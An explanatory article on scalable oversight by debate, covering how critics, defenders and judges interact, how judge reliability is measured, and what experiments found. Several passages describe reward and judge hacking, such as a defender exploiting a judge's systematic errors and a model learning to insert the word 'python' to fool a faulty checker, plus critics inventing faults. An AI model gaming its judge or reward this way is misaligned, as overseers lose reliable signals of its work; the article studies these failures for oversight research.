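# How reliably judges decide between a critique and a defence in AI oversight

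## The critic, the defender and the judge

In oversight by debate, one AI system gives an answer, another may argue against it, and a judge reads both and decides whether the answer stands. The judge can be a person or another AI model. The method is a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Whether it works depends heavily on the judge, who has to choose between two opposed accounts without knowing which is right.

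The defender, also called the proposer, generator or Alice, is the party whose answer the judge evaluates. The critic, often called Bob, examines that answer and may attack it. A rebuttal is a later speech in which one side replies to the other. The ground truth is the known correct answer, which experimenters hide from the judge and use to score the verdict.

### Why a critic might help

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a thirty-page proof is correct. Working alone, the judge must check every line, and even after finding no mistake, cannot be sure there is none. If a critic writes that the inequality on page 19 fails when x is negative, the judge can turn to that page and try a negative number. Confirming a fault that someone has already located usually takes much less work than searching the whole proof for one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) rely on the same difference in *DeepSeekMath-V2*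 when they train models to grade proofs. They say that reviewing the issues a grader has reported is easier than identifying issues from scratch.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which publicly announced the method, compares it to expert witnesses appearing before a jury. Jurors could not do the experts' work, but they may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, applies the idea to systems that match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks. People may be unable to judge these systems' outputs efficiently, so a second superhuman system would point out the flaws.

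Relying on a critic to find faults can go wrong in at least two ways. The critic can report a fault that does not exist, and a judge who could not find the real faults may be no better at dismissing invented ones. The critic can also face an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate, and so be unable to show the judge what is wrong with it.

A wrong verdict does the most lasting damage when it is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. When the score comes from a model judge, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge votes eight times on each answer. The defender's reward, r, is its share of the votes,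 and the critic's is 1 − r, so if six votes go to the defender, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Nobody checks the votes against the right answer. If a defender can win votes more easily by exploiting the judge's systematic errors than by solving the problem, training will reward it for doing so, a failure called judge hacking.

The judge can accept a wrong answer (a false endorsement) or reject a right one (a false rejection). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats false endorsement as more harmful for training, because it teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false rejection only withholds reward from good work. That seems right for the defender, but it is less clear when the critic learns from the same verdicts, because every false rejection then rewards the critic for an unfounded objection.

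In a blog post with the same title as the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only the defender's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie as long as the defender's first answers are correct. The judge therefore has to separate the real objections from the false ones.

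### The proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper behind the announcement, is the starting point for nearly all later work. It describes a game for two agents. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), each trying to maximise its chance of winning. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

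The scheme rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, an agent facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both agents to do so as convincingly as they can, but they say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) restates the assumption as the claim that truth is easier to tell than lies. This is slightly different, because a lie may be easy to tell and still easy to expose. The same paper also raises the question of whether the assumption holds outside domains of easily fact-checkable statements.

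Counting primes is an ideal case for this mechanism. Alice states how many primes there are below some number so large that no judge could count them. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of those figures must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers this takes n splits, so the judge can expose a false total with some addition and one primality test.

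The general version borrows from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge whose checks take time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, the judge computes H(q) and can settle only problems in the class P. If one agent may submit evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", but this reaches only the class NP. With a critic, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "is there an x that H accepts whatever reply y the critic makes?" Each further speech adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of speeches may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge who never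 misapplies H, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, without promising that it holds for real models or people.

Agents in the 2018 game choose what they argue for, so they never have to defend a falsehood. An agent also loses if its opponent exposes a single flaw, however many other arguments it has made. Human debating contests work differently, and Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that a neighbouring point was misleading.

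### One exchange, and the protocols that cut it short

In an invented example, the question is what remainder 2¹⁰⁰ leaves when divided by 101. The defender answers 1, reasoning that 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any odd number n above 1. The critic points out that this rule fails for n = 9, because 2⁸ = 256 = 28 × 9 + 4, which leaves remainder 4. The critic concludes that the answer is wrong. In the rebuttal, the defender replies that 9 is not prime but 101 is, and that the rule holds for all odd primes by Fermat's little theorem. The judge then gives a verdict.

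A judge can confirm the critic's arithmetic in seconds, but a judge who knows no number theory would have more trouble confirming the answer itself, because 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits.

Experimenters vary how much of such an exchange the judge reads, and who decides which side each party takes.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Who sets the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The defender's solution | The defender chooses the answer |
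| Consultancy | One party's case for an answer, sometimes with replies to the judge's questions | The experimenter assigns the answer, right or wrong |
| Open consultancy | One party's case for an answer | That party chooses the answer |
| Debate with assigned sides | Two parties' cases for opposed answers | The experimenter assigns both |
| Debate with a free critic | The solution and the critic's agreement or objection | The defender chooses the answer, the critic chooses a stance |

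Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, run each consultancy question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. As they acknowledge, this makes consultancy easy to beat, because half of the consultants argue for something false with no opponent to contradict them. Open consultancy avoids this problem by letting the consultant choose its answer. It is also closer to the everyday situation in which a person questions one model and decides whether to accept its answer, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) classes as consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also test open debate, where one debater picks an answer and the other must oppose it, which puts it between the assigned and free forms of debate. Their baseline has the judge answer the question without help.

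A critic's freedom to agree depends on its reward as well as its instructions. In the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, the critic declares whether it agrees before the speeches begin, and parties that take the same position can win or lose together. Kenton and colleagues (2026) try a prompt that tells the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they still give it a reward of 1 − r. A critic that confirms a right answer and persuades the judge on all eight votes therefore receives a reward of zero.

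A debate can run with or without a rebuttal. The research group Arcadia Alignment compares judgement after the proposal, after the critique and after the defender's rebuttal; Kenton and colleagues (2026) label the same sequence A, AB and ABA. The critic speaks last in AB and the defender speaks last in ABA, so a judge of the remainder problem would never hear in AB that 101 is prime. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the defender first gives an answer and the critic takes a stance. The two sides then speak simultaneously, so neither can answer the other's speech from the same round.

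### Three questions for the judge

Which side should win depends on what the judge has to decide. If the question is whether the final answer is right, the defender should win the remainder problem, because the remainder is 1. If it is whether the reasoning is sound, the critic should win, because the submitted solution relies on a false rule and the defender gave a valid reason only after the critic objected. If it is who argued better, the result depends on the rebuttal. The defender probably argued better by appealing to Fermat. If the defender had only insisted that the rule was well known, the critic would have argued much better, even though the final answer was right.

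A defender can also refute the critic's only objection and still be wrong about the answer. Suppose the question is instead the remainder when 2⁹⁰ is divided by 91. The same rule again gives 1, but 91 is 7 × 13, which is not prime, and the true remainder is 64. The critic misses this and objects that a power of 2 can never leave an odd remainder. The defender refutes the objection by pointing out that 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

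Kenton and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about the final answer. Under their instructions, the verdict depends solely on the defender's original solution, whose final answer must be correct, so a rebuttal can explain the answer but cannot replace it. Even so, the judge must mark a solution incorrect if it cites an advanced result without proof, which is a requirement on the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of focusing on final answers. A judge who has found a flaw in the derivation can no longer trust the answer but cannot reject it on that ground alone, and may have to solve the problem independently. For example, the counterexample with n = 9 disproves the defender's rule but gives the judge no information about 101.

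Soundness needs a different scale. Shao and colleagues give a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic holds but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. They also check whether the issues a grader reports exist and justify the score, because a grader can give a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, uses a program to test whether the object a model constructs has the required properties, and grades the written proof separately because a valid object does not guarantee a complete proof.

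Under the 2018 rule, the judge decides something closer to who argued better, with truth as a condition. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should still win because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, even if Hawaii would be the best holiday of the three. The verdict is about the exchange, and only the central claim connects it to the truth about holidays.

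### Why the tests use questions with known answers

Debate is meant for work that nobody can mark automatically. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the examples of open-ended research, the quality of writing, and some aspects of programming, since code that passes its tests may still be impossible to maintain. Yet most of the experiments use competition mathematics, programming problems with test cases, and logic puzzles, because counting a judge's mistakes requires knowing the right answers. In the main training runs of Kenton and colleagues (2026), the known answers are used only for measurement, not for the reward. This imitates the situation debate is meant for, in which nobody has the answers, since anyone who had them would train on them directly and would not need a judge.

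The known answers used to score judges must be right. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes machine-generated correctness labels as often wrong. This is a serious defect when the judge's whole task is to say "correct" or "incorrect", because a judge who rightly rejects a bad answer is then recorded as mistaken. The paper reports repairing the labels of one dataset and abandoning several others.

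Irving and colleagues proposed another way to build a test, which is to show the debaters information that the judge cannot see. The debaters' extra knowledge then stands in for better reasoning. It is an imperfect substitute, because a judge who lacks a document can gain from a debate just by hearing the relevant passage, while a judge who can see the whole problem but cannot solve it needs help with the reasoning.

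Arcadia Alignment defends starting with checkable tasks by arguing that if debate training fails there, it will almost certainly fail on fuzzier ones. But success on mathematics would not show that it works on questions of taste or value, where, as Kenton and colleagues (2026) concede, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. For those tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, in place of the ground truth. The score would then be only as trustworthy as that model's judgement.

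## How a judge's reliability is measured

When experimenters know the right answers, they can measure a judge much as doctors measure a diagnostic test. The judge sorts answers into "right" and "wrong", and a comparison with the ground truth puts each verdict into one of four groups. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
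| Judge accepts | 630 true positives (TP) | 180 false positives (FP), or false endorsements |
| Judge rejects | 70 false negatives (FN), or false rejections | 120 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | This judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 0.75 |
| False endorsement rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.60 |
| False rejection rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 0.10 |
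| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.65 |
| Youden's J | 1 − false endorsement rate − false rejection rate | 0.30 |
| F1 for "right" | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.83 |
| F1 for "wrong" | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.49 |
| Macro-F1 | the mean of the two F1 scores | 0.66 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.35 |

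A judge that accepts 630 of 700 right answers and 180 of 300 wrong ones has an accuracy of 0.75, even though it accepts most of the wrong answers. Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong answers equal weight by averaging the share of right answers accepted (0.9) and the share of wrong answers rejected (0.4), which comes to 0.65. Youden's J is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, here 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. It equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

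F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers accepted). The formula leaves out true negatives (wrong answers rejected), so a judge can have a high F1 while handling wrong answers badly. Macro-F1 addresses this by averaging that score with a second F1 that treats "wrong" as the target. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdict and truth when both are coded as 0 or 1.

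### Why the share of right answers matters

A judge who accepts every answer is useless as a check, but has an accuracy of 0.608 if 60.8% of the answers are right. The F1 for "right" is 2 × 0.608 / 1.608 = 0.756 and the F1 for "wrong" is 0, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.378. J is 0 because the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The MCC formula divides zero by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

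Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 over accuracy because the share of right answers differed between their settings and because consultancy tends to make a judge agree with the defender. Accuracy would have favoured judges who fall back on one verdict.

Different measures can also rank the same judges differently. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges that look for rule violations in 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% contain one. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses. Judge B finds 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but A scores higher on J (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, though they acknowledge that no single number settles such a choice. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms,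 so a team that had to investigate every alarm might reasonably prefer B.

Their case for J rests on what happens when people use a judge to compare models. If a share x of a model's answers is right, the judge accepts a share

y = (acceptance rate for right answers) × x + (false endorsement rate) × (1 − x).

When two models differ by Δx in their true share of right answers, the judge's acceptance rates for them therefore differ by J × Δx. The judge in the first table, with a J of 0.3, would accept 75% of answers from a model that is right 50% of the time and 78% from one that is right 60% of the time, so a real difference of ten percentage points would appear as three. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that many evaluations report y as if it were x. Its remedy is to estimate the judge's two error rates from a smaller set of answers that people have also marked,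 then calculate x = (y − false endorsement rate) / J.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which they used each metric to pick which of three judges would best rank five models. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2% of the time, macro-F1 70.7% and accuracy 67.5%. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the judges did worse than chance, and the gaps between metrics might be different for judges that people would consider using.

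Kenton and colleagues (2026) measure their judge by MCC. They give as reasons that it uses all four counts, can detect exploitation by either side, and suffers less than accuracy from an uneven mix of right and wrong answers. It does still suffer somewhat. If s is the share of answers that are right and a is the share the judge accepts, then

MCC = J × √[s(1 − s) / a(1 − a)].

A hypothetical judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.70 when half the answers are right and 0.56 when 90% are right, even though the judge has not changed. This matters when researchers track MCC through training, because training is supposed to change the share of right answers. In the runs of Kenton and colleagues the effect is probably small, since the trained model starts at roughly 65% right answers and peaks near 75%. Over that range, the hypothetical judge's MCC would fall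 only from 0.70 to 0.68.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) compares the common measures property by property. Of these, only balanced accuracy (which the paper calls macro recall) both gives every guesser the same score and stays the same when the mix of classes changes. MCC gives every guesser 0 but depends on the mix, and an additional error can sometimes raise it. Opitz advises reporting more than one number and does not recommend a single measure for everyone. For a judge with two possible verdicts, the false endorsement and false rejection rates are the obvious pair to report.

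### The dispute over macro-F1

Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected to Elasky and colleagues' use of macro-F1. He argued that it gives a higher score to a judge who splits verdicts evenly between "right" and "wrong", even if that judge is guessing. Since consultancy pushes judges towards "right", debate could score higher even when the judge had learned nothing from either.

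The arithmetic supports Michael's claim. If half the answers are right and a judge says "right" at random with probability g, the F1 for "right" is g / (0.5 + g) and the F1 for "wrong" is (1 − g) / (1.5 − g). At g = 0.5, both scores and macro-F1 are 0.5. At g = 0.9, the scores are 0.643 and 0.167, and macro-F1 falls to about 0.405. Michael's quick estimate for the second guesser, 0.18, was too low, but he was right that macro-F1 falls. Both guessers have an accuracy of 0.5 and a J of 0.

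Opitz had already described the general pattern. With two classes, a guesser's macro-F1 is highest, at 0.5, when the guesser picks each class as often as it occurs. An even split of guesses therefore scores best only when the answers are evenly split. A second measure, also called macro-F1, is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and it would have given both of Michael's guessers 0.5. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same verdicts, and Opitz found that only 23.8% of 42 papers describing shared classification tasks gave a formula for their metric.

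In reply, the three researchers accepted that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge marks answers right, and they calculated how large this effect could be. On their programming problems, 73.7% of the stronger Qwen defender's answers were right. The judge marked answers right 79.0% of the time after a debate and 86.4% after a consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487. The bias Michael described could therefore account for about 0.011 of the 0.140 advantage they had measured.

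They also recalculated the results with J, on which all guessers score 0. Debate kept its statistically significant advantage in the five pairings of debater and judge where they had reported one. In those five, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 5.8 to 14.3. In the other three pairings, the confidence intervals for both measures included zero.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy together show which errors changed. In the Qwen programming case, accuracy rose by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy by 14.3. Since 73.7% of the answers were right, these gains imply that the judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 28 percentage points, while its acceptance of right answers barely changed. The paper reports that false positives (wrong answers the judge accepted) fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in its three successful pairings. These figures are consistent if the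 paper counts false positives as a share of all verdicts, because 28% of the 26.3% of answers that are wrong is about 7.4% of the total. A reader who took the paper's figure as a share of wrong answers would greatly underestimate the improvement.

Michael's objection to the metric was therefore valid, but it does not overturn the result. It is a reason to report J or the two error rates as the main figure, because readers then don't have to work out what a judge would have scored by guessing.

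### Separating the argument from everything else

A judge with a high J can tell right answers from wrong ones, but it might have done just as well without the debate. The simplest control is to give the same judge the same answer with no arguments attached. Elasky and colleagues hold the defender's first answer fixed across their protocols, so that no protocol benefits from an easier batch. They then compare the protocols question by question with a paired bootstrap, resampling the questions 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time to see how far it depends on the particular questions used. They separately measure how often the judge model can solve the problems itself, since solving a problem and checking a solution are different abilities.

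A debate also gives the judge more to read than a bare answer does. One test of whether any additional text would help added a second consultant who argued independently for its own answer. This made no detectable difference with the larger of two judges and lowered macro-F1 by 0.056 with the smaller one.

Any change from the baseline needs to be measured separately for right and wrong answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged answers to a set of visual logic puzzles, adding the critic's opening statement raised acceptance of right answers by 33.3 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by 8.5. J rose by about 0.25 because the judge accepted many right answers it had previously rejected, even though the critic did harm as measured by the false endorsement rate alone.

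Another design records the judge's view before and after the arguments to count changes of mind in each direction, which final accuracy alone does not show. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), consultancy moved judges from a true belief to a false one in 22.5% of cases and from a false belief to a true one in 20.0%. Accuracy therefore fell by only 2.5 points, although 42.5% of the judgements changed. In one form of debate, the corresponding figures were 4.35% and 20.65%. However, a judge who has already committed to a view may be reluctant to abandon it. A separate answer-only run avoids that problem but cannot show which judges changed their minds.

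Experimenters who assign the sides can also make exactly half of the defended answers right. Accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and a judge who always accepts scores 0.5. This is why Michael's earlier work could rely on plain accuracy. When defenders choose their own answers, the experimenter doesn't control how many are right, but can weight the results afterwards so that right and wrong answers count equally, which again makes the two measures equal.

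Judges may also favour whoever speaks first or last. If two debaters argue for opposed answers, the experimenter can run each debate in both orders and average the results. A judge who always chose the second speaker would then be right half the time. Comparisons of two written answers can randomise their positions instead, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) does for its model judges. When a critic responds to a defender, the order can't be fully swapped, because the critic needs an answer to criticise. If the judge then sides with the critic too often, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the critic's role or its place in the order.

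A model judge may give different verdicts on the same text, so experimenters often ask several times. Kenton and colleagues (2026) collect eight votes on each answer, which reduces this random variation. If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 75% of the time, a single vote gives a reward of either 0 or 1, while the average of eight votes is usually fairly close to 0.75. But 0.75 is still a high reward for a wrong answer, and more votes will not lower it. Taking the majority verdict would be worse here, because at least five of the eight votes would accept the answer about 89% of the time.

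Repeated votes on the same item are also not independent evidence of how good a judge is. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of trained models treats several attempts at the same question as independent, which makes their stated certainty too high. Hossain and colleagues measured how much this kind of counting can change results when ten judges vote on the same items. In samples of 100 comparisons from one category, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, while a test that counted each comparison once found one 52% of the time.

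### Agreement between judges

When nobody has the right answers, researchers often report how much judges agree. Agreement measures consistency, and judges can be consistently wrong. Suppose two judges give identical verdicts and are right 70% of the time. If one learns to avoid two thirds of its errors, its accuracy rises to 90%, but their agreement falls from 100% to 80%. Training the better judge to copy the worse one would restore full agreement but lower its accuracy to 70% again.

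Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Two judges who each accept 95% of answers at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For these two judges kappa is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern in practice. Where nearly every response was labelled "safe", model judges agreed on most items, but their agreement after correcting for chance was close to zero and sometimes negative. Kappa can also understate a judge's reliability when researchers use it to compare the judge with the ground truth. Collot and colleagues point out that if one kind of answer is rare, kappa can fall towards zero even for a judge who handles the rare kind well.

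Model judges may agree with each other because they read in similar ways. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three models scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the models share their own scoring pattern. That may be so, but the people agreed so little on comprehensiveness that their average is a noisy standard, which no judge could match closely.

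Hossain and colleagues had reference labels, so they could look at errors directly. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they estimate the number of independent judges who would provide as much evidence as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The main group of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.206, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On the same 400 comparisons, those three were right 92% of the time on average, and the group of ten 63%. The better judges made far fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more, so when all three agree, this adds less to a single judge's verdict than the number of judges suggests.

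### Confidence

A judge may also state how confident it is in a verdict. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) defines a calibrated judge as one whose confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. One common measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave most of their verdicts with 90–100% confidence but were right much less often. GPT-4o's average gap was 39 to 47 points, depending on how the researchers obtained the confidence figure.

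A judge can be well calibrated without being accurate. If half the answers are right, a judge who tosses a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Confidence can also rise as accuracy falls, as happened in the consultancies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where judges' average confidence rose from 57.4% to 73.4%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measures human judges' calibration with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, and consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Both groups were therefore slightly worse than the 0.25 baseline before they heard any argument.

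The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A judge who is always 90% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.17. One who is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is better calibrated but has a worse score, 0.24. The improvement under debate could therefore come partly from judges being right more often.

### The accuracy of the trained model

If the verdicts serve as rewards, what finally matters is how good the trained model becomes. J has a direct connection to this. On average a right answer earns the judge's acceptance rate for right answers, and a wrong answer earns the false endorsement rate, so the advantage of being right is exactly J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the consequences for a common training method that compares each answer with others to the same question. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes over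 time at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A positive J makes wrong answers rarer, a J of 0 leaves the model drifting, and a negative J makes wrong answers take over. Under these assumptions, a weak judge with a positive J slows learning without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and training switched from improvement to decline at J = 0, as the equation predicts.

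The two kinds of error may not be interchangeable in practice, although the equation treats them that way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites results from the same experiments at a J of 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false endorsements, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. This modest difference supports the view that false endorsements do more damage.

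The analysis also assumes that errors occur at random among right answers and among wrong ones, but a model in training can learn to produce whatever triggers an error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker of arithmetic answers wrongly accepted those containing the keyword "python". The model trained with this checker ended with a success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The faulty checker would presumably have had a J close to 1 if it had been measured beforehand on ordinary answers, which would rarely contain that word.

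Training with a more accurate judge does not always produce a better model. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker far more accurate than a standard rule-based one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. They also report that a judge working from a checklist did worse than specialised reward models on a standard test but produced better trained models. A judge's accuracy before training still gives some indication of how training will turn out. In another study, training made the model worse when the judge was right at most 81% of the time and improved it when the judge was right at least 92% of the time.

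A judge's error rates can also change as the answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring both error rates, or J, on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. The reward alone can rise even as the model becomes less accurate. If the judge from the first table begins to accept 80% of wrong answers instead of 60%, while the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, the share of answers accepted rises from 81% to 86.5%. Anyone watching only the reward would think the model had improved. Kenton and colleagues (2026) therefore track the reward, the judge's MCC and the model's accuracy separately, and treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

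## How judges use a critique and the reply to it

In the first debate experiments that worked, the debaters had read a document that the judge had not. When later experimenters let the judge see everything, debate helped much less.

### From hidden stories to visible problems

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judge saw the arguments and any short passages the debaters quoted, which software marked as genuine. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. With GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, judges did equally well under both protocols.

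Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after one round or right after changing their mind, so the debaters could not respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. In 46% of the mistakes, the debater arguing for the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a clear benefit with models as debaters. They used the same kind of story, again hidden from the judge:

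| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between guessing and reading.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. When only the debaters could read an article, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than without one, but giving the judge the article worked even better. On mathematics, logic and knowledge questions that everyone could see in full, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse. Much of the benefit on the article tasks therefore probably came from the debaters' quotations.

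In the same experiments, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice in open debate than in open consultancy, and slightly worse at accepting a right one. This may be partly because debate made judges more doubtful in general, since a judge who rejected more answers would show the same pattern.

### Critiques that find faults and invent them

Other work gave people a model's critique to read, without a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, people reported flaws in 54% of a model's answers when working alone and in 78% when they had model critiques. Their average rating of the answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9 with the critiques. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though the number of serious ones also rose. These counts don't measure how many of the flaws were real.

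McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had a better test for this because they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so they knew where the faults were. CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 and trained to write critiques, caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than the reviewers did.

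When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, they wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They often deleted comments, and their reviews contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but still more than unaided reviews.

McAleese and colleagues found that a critique making more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. They could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would be best for training. The balance also affects how much weight a judge should give an objection. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and a critic objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones. Justified objections then make up 27% of all cases and unjustified ones 28%, so an objection on its own is slightly more likely to be unjustified than justified. A more cautious critic might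 object to 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Six out of seven of its objections would be justified, but it would miss three times as many wrong answers.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it named a problem, a person who read the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. However, the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT named a problem, so the comparison does not show how much the critique's wording influenced the reader.

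### Five pairs of models

Elasky and Nakasako went back to debate with everything visible in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026). Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of their 16 conditions and better in one. The worst failures came when two debaters each wrote a program and the judge could accept both, one or neither. The judge accepted 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, 39% after two consultancies and 30% after reading the programs alone. Elasky and Nakasako attributed this to the judge watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that one debater must be right.

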